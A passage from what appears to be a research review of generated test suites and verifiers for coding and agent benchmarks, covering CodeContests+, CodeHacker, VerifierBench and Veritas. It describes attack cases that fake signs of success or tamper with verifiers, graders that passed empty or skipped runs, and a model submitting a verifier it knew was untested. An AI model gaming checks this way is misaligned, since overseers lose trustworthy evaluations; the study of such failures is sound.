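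Before attacking any submissions, the agent attacks the validator and the checker. It tries to make the validator accept a forbidden input or reject an unusual but valid one, and to make the checker accept a wrong output or reject a right one. Each time it succeeds, the flawed program is rewritten. In CodeContests+, it found validators wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting inputs. One accepted exponents from 1 to 60 where the problem allows 0 to 29, and another allowed almost two million friendships where the limit is 100,000.

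The model might be mistaken about which output is right, so Shi and colleagues restrict attacks on the checker to very small inputs, require step-by-step reasoning and have a second model audit the result. Human experts wrote or patched the validator or checker in fewer than 5% of cases. The table shows the effect of each step on 1,000 problems that need a special checker. The last column is again calculated.

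| Version of CodeContests+ | TPR | TNR | Normalised balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| With repaired validators | 95.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 |
| With repaired checkers as well | 96.6 | 84.0 | 80.7 |
| With attack inputs as well | 96.4 | 96.1 | 92.4 |

Repairing the validators slightly lowered the true negative rate (TNR), because some wrong programs had failed only on inputs the problem forbids.

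The final step also lowered the TPR slightly. Shi and colleagues regard this as a correction, arguing that the new inputs expose bugs in programs the site had accepted. That is plausible given the successful hacks on Codeforces, but the TPR would also fall if the new tests were wrong and rejected correct programs.

Scores from different papers are not comparable. Cai and colleagues measured a TPR of 68% for HardTests, while Shi and colleagues measured 98% on ordinary problems and 87% on those that need a special checker. Shi and colleagues first removed invalid inputs and used their own repaired checkers, which probably explains part of the gap. Given the much higher figures elsewhere, a difference in set-up is a more likely cause of the 68% than the one Cai and colleagues suggest, which is that HardTests concentrates too much on edge cases and so rejects valid programs.

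### Do the gains extend to unseen solutions?

Cai and colleagues scored their final tests on the same submissions they had used for feedback, and Shi and colleagues counted submissions that their agent had specifically attacked. Neither team describes a held-out set.

The risk is smaller than it was for AutoPyVerifier, whose checks could encode a detail of one output. A test can't do this because the reference solution determines the expected output. A program that fails a valid test under a sound checker is wrong on that input. It remains uncertain how many other wrong programs the same test would catch.

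The first version of the CodeContests-O suite gives a cautious estimate of the suite's quality, because GPT-5 wrote it before seeing any verdicts on its tests. It scored 75.5 points, more than every earlier suite in the comparison. Refinement added 4.8 points, 3.3 of them from TPR, and only these 4.8 could come from fitting the pool. Forbidden inputs and faulty checkers can affect any correct program, so fixing them should help with unseen ones too. The 1.5-point gain in TNR is less certain to carry over to unseen programs, though contestants tend to repeat each other's mistakes.

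The loop can also fit the tests to errors in the labels. If a submission labelled correct has an undiscovered bug, a valid test that exposes the bug will be reported as a cause of false negatives. Under its instructions, the model should then replace the command that produced the test. The measured TPR would rise, but the suite would become slightly worse at catching incorrect solutions.

CodeHacker's large gain needs more caution. The attack inputs raised the TNR from 84% to 96%, catching about three quarters of the wrong submissions that had slipped through. The agent had tailored its attacks to exactly these submissions, so the 96% mainly shows how often those attacks succeeded. Some attacks may work on many programs, but others are very specific, such as inputs that make two strings collide under one program's hash function.

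Training provides indirect evidence about the tests, because a policy writes new programs that were not used to refine them. The results below are the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved at the first attempt. The training set-up and the problems differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Newer tests compared with earlier ones | Before training | Earlier tests | Newer tests |
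|---|---|---|---|
| HardTests and TACO | 38.5 | 37.0 | 39.4 |
| CodeContests-O and CodeContests+ 5x | 25.1 | 29.6 | 34.6 |
| CodeHacker's suite and CodeContests+ | 42.5 | 43.9 | 46.7 |

The newer tests did better each time, but some of the differences are small. Shi and colleagues' percentages for easy, medium and hard problems correspond to 126 and 134 solved problems out of 287, a difference that chance could produce. The 9.5-point gain that Cai and colleagues highlight is over the model before reinforcement learning. The gain is 7.5 points over training with the original CodeContests and 5.0 points over training with CodeContests+ 5x.

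Tests that score better on the solution pool also don't reliably produce better models. CodeContests+ 1x is 5 points ahead of CodeContests in normalised balanced accuracy, yet the model trained on it did slightly worse (26.5% against 27.1%). Cai and colleagues did not report results for a model trained on their tests from before the feedback, which would have isolated the feedback loop's effect on training.

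Researchers could test this directly with little effort by giving the loop half of the submissions for each problem and scoring the resulting tests on the other half. Because He and colleagues found such different results for humans and models, they could improve the check further by adding programs written by the kind of model that the tests will later be used to judge.

### Tests for problems that have no labelled solutions

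All of these suites are for problems with known solutions. Two other methods train on such problems and then apply the learned skill to new ones.

In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train an agent to find an input on which two candidate programs give different outputs. The agent can run both programs as it searches. It earns 1 for a valid input that produces different outputs, 0 for a valid input that doesn't and −1 for an invalid input. If a problem has only one correct output for each valid input, different outputs on a valid input prove that at least one of the programs is wrong.

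A new problem has no reference solution to check which candidate program is right when their outputs differ, so Ma and colleagues run all the candidates on every input and choose one by vote. On each input, the programs that produce the most common output get a point, and the program with the most points wins. The table shows the results of choosing among 64 programs written by Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 512 inputs per problem.

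| Benchmark | No selection | Vote on random inputs | Vote on the agent's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 62.8 | 70.2 | 74.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 66.2 | 70.4 | 73.7 |
| OJBench | 28.9 | 34.1 | 34.9 |
| ICPC-Eval | 16.6 | 22.2 | 25.8 |
| Codeforces | 33.2 | 40.1 | 46.4 |

The agent's inputs were better on all five benchmarks, though only slightly on OJBench. The main weakness is the vote. If most of the candidates share a bug, their wrong answer wins, and an input that triggers the bug will count against the correct programs.

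The agent can also expose errors in a benchmark's tests. In one problem, a player repeatedly removes two adjacent numbers from a list and scores the difference between them. For the list 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96, two programs that had passed the official tests gave 159 and 167 as the highest possible total. The correct answer is 159, so the tests had accepted a wrong program.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, train a model to write each test's expected output as well as its input. A test is sound if the reference solution produces that output. In the first stage of training, the model earns a reward for any sound test that it hasn't copied from the problem statement. In the second, the test must also make a particular wrong program fail. The first stage rewards soundness alone because a weak model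 almost never meets both conditions at first, so it would get almost no reward to learn from. The same model also learns to solve the problems, and the wrong programs come from its own recent failed attempts.

On a new problem, the model writes tests for each of its $N$ candidate programs and chooses the candidate that passes the most. Let $\alpha$ be the share of tests that are unsound and $\delta$ the share that are sound and catch a wrong candidate, taking the candidate that the tests catch least often. If $\delta$ exceeds $\alpha$, the tests are independent and at least one candidate is correct, the chance of choosing a wrong candidate with $K$ tests is at most

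$$(N-1)\exp\left(-\frac{K(\delta-\alpha)^2}{2}\right)$$

The bound explains the two aims of the training, which are to lower $\alpha$ in the first stage and raise $\delta$ in the second, but it is not much use as a guarantee. On TACO, Xu and colleagues used 16 candidates and 16 tests, so the bound falls below 1 only if $\delta - \alpha$ is greater than 0.58. With a more modest difference of 0.3, about 127 tests would be needed to bring it down to 5%.

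The measured gains are more convincing. On LiveCodeBench, a 7B model solved 28.6% of problems at the first attempt before training, and 43.0% when it used its own tests to choose among 32 attempts. After training, the figures were 37.0% and 48.8%. But the untrained model had already reached 46.0% with the few public tests that come with the problems, which suggests that a few reliable tests can be more useful than a larger number of doubtful ones.

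### What each method needs to know

The methods differ in how much ground truth they use.

| Method | Needed to build the tests or train the model | Needed to judge programs for a new problem |
|---|---|---|
| HardTests | At least two correct solutions that agree | The same again |
| CodeContests+ | A correct solution | The same again |
| CodeContests-O | A reference solution and many labelled submissions | The same again |
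| CodeHacker | A reference solution, official verdicts and occasional expert help | The same again |
| Ma and colleagues | Labelled solutions and reliable tests | Several candidate programs |
| Xu and colleagues | A reference solution and reliable tests | Several candidate programs |

The first four methods all get the expected outputs by running a correct program, so the model only has to think of good inputs. Outside contests, the model often has to specify the correct behaviour too, and it makes many mistakes in doing so. Gupta and Joshi's survey of October 2026 cites a study of software environments for coding agents in which 61.9% of LLM-written repair tests were defective and rejected the reference patch, the fix already known to be correct. Weak tests in these environments had also let incorrect patches through. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software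 bugs, an automated attacker found a known-incorrect patch that passed. The model-written tests replaced these wrong acceptances with wrong rejections. Running the reference patch against the new tests would have exposed the defective ones, but that requires a reference patch.

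## Benchmarks: verifiers written from the task description alone

A task collected from real use, unlike a contest problem, usually comes with only an instruction and a software environment, and the verifier's author has to work out from these what counts as success.

Writing a verifier from the task description alone is in one respect harder than doing the task. A solver needs only one valid output, while a verifier has to accept every valid output, including those its author never thought of, and reject the invalid ones. VerifierBench, which Yin and colleagues published in October 2026, measures how well language models write such verifiers.

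### How VerifierBench works

For each task, a model gets the same instruction and environment as an agent solving the task, plus a description of the input its verifier will receive. It can explore the environment, run code there and test its draft verifier on made-up outputs. It then submits one program that returns PASS or FAIL. Yin and colleagues run this program on hidden cases, each a labelled attempt at the task.

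The 222 tasks come from six benchmarks and fall into three types. The state tasks include customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to TauBench. The code tasks are real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified.

| Type | Tasks | What the verifier judges | Valid cases | Invalid cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 95 | The functions an agent called and their arguments | 734 | 2,214 |
| State | 80 | A record of the agent's actions, or its code, which the verifier can replay in the environment | 642 | 769 |
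| Code | 47 | A patch to a repository | 190 | 444 |

Of the 4,993 cases, 222 are reference solutions and 1,344 are valid variants. Of the variants, 840 change only the presentation and 504 use a different implementation or route. A verifier that accepts only the reference solution will wrongly reject these variants. The invalid cases comprise 2,629 ordinary errors, such as partial or nearly correct solutions, and 798 attacks, which exploit a missing check, fake a sign of success or interfere with the verifier.

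Each source benchmark has its own official verifier. Yin and colleagues labelled every case as they built it, then put the cases and the official verifiers through six checks:

- Replay: the official verifier's verdict on each case must match the label. The researchers settle any disagreement by going back to the task's requirements.
- Repeatability: running the official verifier again from the same starting state must give the same verdict.
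- Provenance: every recorded verdict must be traceable to the exact case and verifier version that produced it.
- Consistency: two cases that look identical to a verifier must not have opposite labels.
- Trivial baselines: the cases must expose a verifier that accepts everything, one that rejects everything and one that accepts only the reference solution.
- Mutation: if someone alters one check in the official verifier, the verdict on at least one case must change. The researchers made 1,410 such alterations, and the cases exposed all of them.

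The audit removed 45 of the original 267 tasks because their official verifiers or answer keys were faulty. These included all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. On 35 of them, the code that parsed the test results counted skipped tests as passes. Another task's verifier treated a browser's failure to start as evidence that a web page was safe, and the last task's verifier gave different verdicts on the same case. Five tool-call tasks had answer keys that contradicted the stated rules on default arguments. On three SWE-bench tasks, the verifier parsed part of the test output incorrectly and gave full marks to an empty report, so a patch that did nothing could pass.

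Passing the audit doesn't prove that a label is right, because the official verifier and the person who built the case may both be wrong in the same way. The scores therefore measure agreement with official verifiers that have passed a fairly demanding check.

### Results for 19 models

Yin and colleagues ran all 19 models in Pi, an open-source harness (the software that calls a model and runs its tools). The table shows eight of these models. All figures are percentages except normalised balanced accuracy, which is in points.

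| Model | TPR | TNR | Normalised balanced accuracy | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4 | 94.6 | 62.1 | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7 | 86.3 | 54.0 | 13.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2 | 83.2 | 53.4 | 13.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8 | 96.0 | 52.9 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.5 | 96.3 | 52.9 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5 | 79.2 | 44.8 | 10.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.7 | 82.5 | 14.2 | 4.0 |
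| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1 | 89.5 | 10.6 | 3.7 |

Across all 19 models, normalised balanced accuracy ranges from 10.6 to 62.1. Every model's verifiers reject invalid outputs (TNR 79.2% to 96.3%) more reliably than they accept valid ones (TPR 21.1% to 70.2%). Some valid outputs are not accepted because the verifier crashes or times out, but for every model, more than half of the valid outputs not accepted are explicitly rejected.

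The type of task makes a large difference:

| Type | Mean TPR | Mean TNR | Best model | Its normalised balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 79.2 | 85.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.2 |
| State | 27.7 | 85.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.6 |
| Code | 40.2 | 90.6 | Kimi K3 | 76.9 |

On state tasks, every model's verifiers accepted fewer than half of the valid cases. A likely reason is that a state verifier often has to replay the attempt and determine what the database should look like afterwards, whereas a tool-call verifier only has to check a list of calls. On tool-call tasks, not all verifiers were too strict. Eight of the 19 models had a higher TPR than TNR, and Claude Opus 4.8's verifiers accepted 31% of the attacks.

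A verifier that rejects everything resists every attack, so attack resistance means little without the true positive rate (TPR). On code tasks, verifiers written by 17 models accepted 0.0% of the attacks, yet their normalised balanced accuracy ranged from −25.9 to 76.9.

Changing the harness can matter as much as changing the model. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 54.0 to 66.2 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent tool, which was the best result among 36 combinations of model and harness. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 52.9 to 26.2 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. These comparisons don't isolate the harness, because reasoning settings also differed. Thinking was on in the surviving Claude Code records and off in the Pi records that include the setting. Each model wrote only one verifier per task in each harness, and Yin and colleagues did no significance tests, so small differences in rank may be due to chance.

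One retail task shows how the harness can affect the result. The customer wants to exchange an earbud for one with a different water resistance. In Claude Code, the model carried out the correct exchange in the environment, saved the resulting database and wrote a verifier that compared later attempts with it. This verifier accepted all nine valid cases. In Pi, the model's shell commands failed because a system tool was missing, so it based its verifier on an expected exchange it had been unable to run, and the verifier rejected all nine valid cases.

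### Verifiers that reject every case

In saved results for nine of the models, between 87.9% and 96.0% of each model's false rejections came from verifiers that returned FAIL on every case of their task, valid or invalid. Yin and colleagues call these verifiers all-reject. A valid output's chance of passing therefore varies greatly by task, rather than being about two in three on every task, as a TPR of 67% might suggest.

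The valid cases for a task are similar because most variants differ from a reference solution only in presentation. If a verifier contains a condition that the reference solution fails, most of the variants will probably fail it too, and so will many of the invalid cases, which are often altered versions of the same solution. Part of the concentration therefore reflects how the researchers built the cases. A wider range of valid solutions might have revealed more verifiers that accept some valid solutions and reject others.

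All-reject verifiers lowered the average TPR and slightly raised the average TNR in a separate batch written by GPT-6 Astra in Pi with low reasoning effort. Of the 222 verifiers, 123 accepted every valid case, 23 accepted some and 76 accepted none. Of those 76, 75 rejected every case, valid or invalid. The batch averaged a TPR of 64.0%, a TNR of 95.0% and a normalised balanced accuracy of 59.0. Since an all-reject verifier has a TPR of 0% and a TNR of 100%, the averages for the other 147 tasks were a TPR of about 97%, a TNR of about 92% and a normalised balanced accuracy of about 89.

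On this evidence, the model writes a good verifier for about two thirds of the tasks and a useless one for most of the rest. A known-correct probe would identify every verifier that rejects everything, but here the author would have to solve the task to get one. Without a probe, a developer who filters training data would lose a third of the tasks, probably including a large share of the state tasks.

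### The missing query in a banking task

A τ²-bench task about keeping a credit-card customer shows how a verifier can end up rejecting everything. The agent must submit the card application the customer asked for and record the closure reason. Its permitted tools include a read-only query for the customer's dispute history.

GPT-6 Astra, working in Claude Code, wanted its verifier to catch agents that make unrelated changes. It listed the tools it thought an agent might need and rejected any others. In outline:

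```
ALLOWED = {...}   # omits get_user_dispute_history_7291

for call in attempt.calls:
    if call.name not in ALLOWED:
        return "FAIL"   # "Unrelated or unsupported mutation"
return replay_and_check(attempt)
```

All nine valid cases look up the dispute history, so the verifier rejected them all without replaying any in the environment. Its error message wrongly calls the query a mutation, meaning an operation that changes data.

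The check had a reasonable aim, but its author mistakenly listed the steps they expected a good agent to take, when the task only rules out certain changes. Comparing the database before and after the attempt could detect unrelated changes without a list of permitted queries.

The model tried to test its draft on an invented attempt that it treated as correct. This attempt also left out the dispute query, so it couldn't have exposed the omission. The verifier couldn't replay the attempt in any case, because the model had already used all 20 environment executions allowed for each task. The model noted that it hadn't confirmed that the verifier would accept a correct attempt, but submitted it anyway.

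### Self-tests that miss the problem

Yin and colleagues traced 119 false rejections by 16 of GPT-6 Astra's verifiers to unjustified checks, which enforce conditions the task doesn't require. For eight of these verifiers, the self-tests passed but used only solutions that the unjustified check already allowed. The researchers call this confirmatory self-testing.

One example involves a bug in the web framework Django that concerns wrong references in database queries. The model's verifier rejected any patch that edited a file named `__init__.py`, apparently to protect the tests from tampering. But Django also keeps ordinary source code in files with this name, and all four valid cases edited one, so the verifier rejected them all. The model had worked on getting the test to run, fixing the patch format and resetting the environment, until its own correct patch passed and the bad ones failed.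 Its correct patch edited `query.py`, so this work didn't test the rule about file names.

More tests of the same kind would not have helped. Nor would more invalid patches, because an invalid patch may break both a real requirement and the unjustified rule, and the verifier then rejects it correctly but for the wrong reason. In Claude Code, the same model wrote a verifier for this task without the rule, and that verifier judged all 14 cases correctly. Its self-tests had also edited only `query.py`, so better testing doesn't explain the difference.

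The same pattern explains why the booking-cancellation program from the first section rejected everything. It required the raw text of the agent's calls to be valid JSON, although the task didn't ask for this. Its self-test supplied only calls that another program had already parsed, so the test never ran the check on the raw text.

For the other eight verifiers, including the banking one, no correct solution passed during self-testing. The model submitted them despite this warning, and they rejected all 72 valid cases they judged. When a self-test fails, either the verifier or the test may be broken, and a model with no executions left can't run another test to check which.

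Yin and colleagues chose these examples to explain failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each pattern is. They also inferred the causes by reading the code and did not remove the suspect checks to see whether the valid cases would then pass. They advise tracing every condition back to the task and testing it with a solution that varies something the task permits, such as omitting an argument that has a default value. This seems sensible, but they did not test the advice. It also assumes that the model can recognise an unjustified condition when prompted to check for one. That depends on the gap between judging an answer and writing a rule for it, which the next section discusses.

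### More reasoning and a limited budget

Asking GPT-6 Astra to reason harder barely changed its overall score in either harness, with a rise of 0.5 points in Pi and a fall of 1.3 in Claude Code. High effort improved the code verifiers by 3.8 points in Pi and 1.4 in Claude Code, but worsened the state verifiers by 5.4 and 3.6. On tool-call tasks in Pi, high effort led to 63 more correct acceptances and 128 new false ones.

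Higher effort had a much clearer effect on the execution budget. The model used up its 20 executions on 77 of the 127 state and code tasks in Pi, up from 4, and on 98 in Claude Code, up from 21. On 30 of the 32 τ²-bench tasks in Pi, the high-effort model used up the budget before it started writing the verifier, so it had no executions left for testing. This may be why the state verifiers got worse, although Yin and colleagues did not run the experiment with a larger budget. Reserving some executions for the finished verifier would be an easy change to try.

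### Veritas: a harness for writing verifiers

If the harness matters this much, it makes sense to design one for the purpose. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, did so in November 2026. Three of them had also worked on VerifierBench. Their harness adds instructions and reference material to OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and produces a verifier in four steps:

1. Packaging. A small program turns the task into a sealed environment that contains only what the author of the verifier may see. The code that generates verifiers has no access to the labels.
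2. Generation. The agent explores the environment and writes the verifier. A contract specifies which file to write and what inputs the program will receive.
3. Probe and repair. An automatic check looks for a verifier that crashes or accepts an attempt known to be wrong, such as one that does nothing. If it finds either problem, the agent gets one chance to write a new version.
4. Delivery. The system collects the verifier, and separate code scores it later.

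Any coding agent could follow these steps, but Veritas adds three things to the generation step. The first is an evidence header, which lists all the evidence the verifier will have when it judges an attempt, such as the conversation and the database before and after. Every check must use only this evidence. If comparing the two databases can settle a requirement, the comparison overrides the conversation, because an agent can easily write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so. If no evidence can settle a requirement, the verifier's author must leave it unchecked rather than invent a substitute.

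The second addition is a searchable library of 19,603 rules from finance, law, airlines and banking, for obligations that a task leaves unstated. The author consults it only when the verifier will receive the agent's messages. The third is a list of nine authoring principles, including judging outcomes instead of implementation details, using the weakest comparison that still separates right from wrong, and always delivering a file that loads.

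Zhang and colleagues compared Veritas with seven unmodified harnesses, all running the same model, GLM-5.2. They measured agreement with the official verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of verdicts that match the labels, and $p_e$ is the share that would match by chance, given how often the verifier returns PASS and how often the label is PASS. Their version, $\kappa^*$, counts a missing verdict as wrong. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a constant verifier.

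| Benchmark | Tasks | Seven unmodified harnesses | OpenCode alone | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 58 | 0.16 to 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | 0.40 to 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | −0.04 to 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 39 | −0.20 to 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

Veritas comes first on all four benchmarks, but its lead over the best unmodified harness is only 0.03 to 0.08. Two runs of unmodified Claude Code on τ²-bench differed by 0.08, so none of these leads is convincing on its own. The researchers also used the τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks in the table to design the additions. The two terminal benchmarks are better evidence because the researchers introduced them after the design was final.

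Results for other models are mixed. With Qwen3.7-Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash, Veritas beat each vendor's own harness on all four benchmarks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex beat Veritas on all three benchmarks that the researchers could score.

Removing one addition at a time shows what each contributes:

| Version | τ²-bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Full Veritas | 0.787 | 0.741 |
| Without the evidence header | 0.726 | 0.579 |
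| Without the rule library | 0.472 | 0.741 |
| Without the authoring principles | 0.250 | 0.709 |
| OpenCode alone | 0.563 | 0.678 |

The library isn't used on SWE-bench, where the verifier doesn't see the agent's messages. The evidence header helps there mostly by making the model more likely to deliver a working verifier. Without it, the number of attempts with no verdict rose from 15 to 46. A version with the header and the rules but not the principles scored 0.250, far below OpenCode alone, because the model used the extra information to write more checks, and these rejected more correct attempts.

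### Does Veritas fix the false rejections?

The Veritas and VerifierBench scores are not comparable because the tasks, attempts and measures all differ. But Zhang and colleagues report acceptance and rejection rates for Terminal-Bench, where they also added the Veritas material to Claude Code. A missing verdict counts as wrong in these figures.

| Attempts judged correctly | OpenCode alone | Veritas | Claude Code alone | Claude Code with the additions |
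|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | 36% | 45% | 42% | 52% |
| Attempts that do nothing | 94% | 97% | 82% | 100% |
| Incomplete or corrupted solutions | 89% | 89% | 79% | 94% |

Veritas accepts 15 of the 33 reference solutions, three more than OpenCode alone. Only 7 of its 189 verdicts on this benchmark are missing, so it must have explicitly rejected at least 11 correct solutions. This is the same problem VerifierBench found, though it is smaller here.

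The repair step can do little to fix a verifier that rejects every attempt, because it checks for verifiers that crash or accept a bad attempt, and an all-reject verifier does neither.

The additions do prevent some false rejections. In one airline task, a customer with silver membership books a basic-economy ticket and wants to use the full free baggage allowance. Claude Code alone searched the database, found no basic-economy booking with a bag and concluded that the allowance was zero, so its verifier rejected a correct booking with one bag. With the library, it found a rule from another task that tied the allowance to membership, and inferred that one bag was more likely. However, the library's airline section comes from other τ²-bench tasks, and a developer in a new domain may have nothing so closely related.

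In other cases, the verifier avoids a false rejection by checking less. One Terminal-Bench task asks which positions in several protein sequences carry an unnamed feature. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google's own harness guessed the answer and wrote the guess into the verifier, which then rejected the reference solution. The Veritas verifier checked only the format and whether every listed position held the amino acid cysteine, as in all the training examples. It judged all seven test attempts correctly, but the six wrong ones had either no answer file or a damaged one. A correctly formatted list of the wrong cysteines would apparently pass.

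The test also provides little evidence about whether Veritas falsely rejects other valid solutions, because the only correct attempt on τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified is usually a single agent run or the official patch. Running Veritas on VerifierBench, which has 504 alternative implementations and routes, would test this much more directly.

### Earlier work on executable specifications

Researchers studied a simpler version of the problem, for single functions, before they studied agent tasks. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023), Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues asked models to turn a function's description into a postcondition, a statement about the function's inputs and output that must be true after it runs. They call this problem nl2postcond.

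One of their examples shows a limit that no harness can remove. The task description is for a function that removes numbers with duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the function could return either 1, 3, 4 or 1, 2, 3, 4 and still fit the description. The programmer wanted the first, but GPT-4 wrote a postcondition for each reading.

For 164 short Python problems, the researchers called a postcondition correct if the reference solution satisfied it on every test input. They then measured how many distinct buggy programs each correct postcondition caught. GPT-4's results depended on whether they asked it to capture the function's whole behaviour or just one aspect:

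| Request | Correct postconditions | Problems with a correct one among ten | Buggy programs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole behaviour | 63% | 88% | 85% |
| One aspect | 77% | 96% | 52% |

More ambitious checks are wrong more often but catch more bugs when they are right. Veritas's principle of the weakest comparison involves the same trade-off. The 96% is also less useful than it looks, because picking the correct postcondition out of ten requires the reference solution. Postconditions from GPT-4 and a weaker open model together caught 64 of 525 real bugs in Java projects. The models date from 2023, so the trade-off is more relevant today than the exact rates.

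*CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, April 2026) extended the idea to 2,494 programming problems and 500 issues in real repositories. A model writes a precondition, which defines the allowed inputs, as well as a postcondition. If the task is to find two numbers in a list with a given sum, the postcondition checks that the answer gives two different positions and that the numbers there add up to the target. This check is much simpler than finding the pair, and it accepts the positions in either order.

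A specification passes only if it accepts every valid test and rejects every invalid one. The best of 15 models wrote passing specifications for 47.0% of the problems and 20.2% of the repository issues. Chen and colleagues conclude that specifications tend to be too loose for single functions and too strict for repositories. Both findings depend heavily on the all-or-nothing scoring, though the second would fit the results for agents well. The table compares the all-or-nothing scores with the average share of tests that the same specifications judged correctly. Each cell gives the result for valid tests, then for invalid ones.

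| Model | Functions, all tests right | Functions, share right | Repositories, all tests right | Repositories, share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 82.0 / 59.7 | 88.5 / 95.5 | 19.6 / 45.8 | 45.0 / 46.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 / 52.8 | 94.8 / 94.3 | 30.8 / 53.0 | 58.1 / 53.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0 / 46.0 | 94.9 / 91.8 | 37.4 / 57.2 | 67.9 / 57.9 |

Both patterns largely disappear when we count the share of tests, and for two of these models the repository pattern reverses. The number of tests probably explains this. A repository issue has about 123 valid tests and only about three invalid ones, so a single error is much more likely among the valid tests. For functions, the labels may also contribute, because Chen and colleagues treat any output that differs from the official answer as invalid. If a problem has several right answers, a good specification could appear too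 loose because it accepts one of the others.

VerifierBench has more invalid cases than valid ones and averages the share of correct verdicts, so this effect can't explain its low TPR. It also includes valid alternatives, which neither earlier study tested in this way. It therefore provides stronger evidence than CodeSpecBench that generated verifiers are too strict, at least for state and code tasks.

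Even poor specifications can help rank solutions. Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-32B write ten solutions to each programming problem, along with a specification and five test inputs, and choose the solution that satisfied the specification most often. Only 13.1% of its specifications passed the full test, but the share of problems solved by the chosen solution rose from 71.2% to 73.9%. Ranking can tolerate more errors than acceptance, because a check that wrongly fails all ten solutions leaves their order unchanged.

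## Controlled experiments and agent traces: why valid answers are rejected

On VerifierBench, a model sometimes solved a task correctly but wrote a verifier that rejected every valid solution. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026; a different team from CodeSpecBench's) studied this gap under controlled conditions by asking models both to judge single candidates and to write a definition of which candidates are acceptable.

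Chen and colleagues call the second task authoring. The model writes a list or a test suite, which should accept every acceptable candidate and no others. They score both tasks with the F1 of the accept class, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compare them on four kinds of material:

- Words. Each of 240 items shows 15 words and a rule, such as having at least eight letters. The model lists the words that fit, or judges them one at a time.
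- Whole numbers. The format is the same, with rules such as being prime.
- Code. The model reads the description of a function and writes a test suite, or judges one solution. The problems come from HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with much larger official test suites.
- Synonyms. The model lists every word with a given meaning. The reference is WordNet, a lexical database.

The table gives the range of scores for four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

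| Material | Judging | Authoring |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.60–0.77 | 0.26–0.48 |
| Whole numbers | 0.94–1.00 | 0.66–0.79 |
| Code | 0.74–0.90 | 0.31–0.59 |
| Synonyms | 0.33–0.79 | 0.15–0.25 |

WordNet lacks many synonyms, so some of the words marked wrong in the last row are probably right. The words and numbers don't have this problem because a short program can compute the exact answer.

The models score poorly when asked to list words. Copying out all 15 words would score just under 0.5, and even the largest model did no better. Much of the difficulty comes from the answer format. When the 72B model labelled every word yes or no in a single response, it scored 0.71, almost the same as when it judged the words one at a time (0.72). In one test, 42% of the words the 3B model listed weren't on the list it had been given.

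### Test suites that reject correct code

For code, Chen and colleagues ran each model's suites on 1,560 correct and 904 wrong solutions to the 164 problems. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Judging F1 | Correct solutions its suites accept | Wrong solutions its suites reject | Suites' normalised balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.76 | 33% | 94% | 27 |
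| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 | 19% | 98% | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.74 | 29% | 97% | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.90 | 42% | 97% | 39 |

The suites accept only 19% to 42% of the correct solutions. A second set of problems, MBPP+, gave similar results.

The comparison with judging is weaker than it looks, because this F1 favours a lenient judge. Because 63% of the pool is correct, a judge that approved everything would score 0.78. The 3B and 14B models score below that, so their judgments may contain little information. For the other two models, judging does outperform the suites. Their judging scores of 0.85 and 0.90 on this pool imply a normalised balanced accuracy of at least about 40 and 59, compared with 17 and 39 for the suites.

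To find out why the suites were so strict, Chen and colleagues looked at 164 suites that the 14B model wrote from a different prompt. Only 34 accepted the reference solution, while 15 crashed and 115 ran properly but contained an assertion that the reference solution failed. In one problem, the function must split a string of parentheses into balanced groups. The description doesn't mention malformed strings, but the model's suite requires an error for them. The reference solution raises no error, so the suite rejects it. More often, the model miscalculated an expected output.

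A test suite with either mistake tends to reject nearly all correct programs. If a function has only one right output for an input, a wrong expected value fails every program that computes the right one. Suites that accepted the reference solution rejected at most about 5% of the other correct solutions. VerifierBench's verifiers were similarly split between good programs and useless ones.

The wording of the prompt also affects how many correct solutions the suites accept. Across four prompts, the 14B model's suites accepted between 29% and 51% of correct solutions. A developer could therefore gain a lot from trying several prompts, although with even the best one, the suites rejected about half of the correct solutions.

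### Stating the rule, and time to reason

Chen and colleagues also asked the models to write the word rules as Python functions instead of listing the matching words. For the rule about eight letters, the function needs one line:

```
def accepts(w):
    return len(w) >= 8
```

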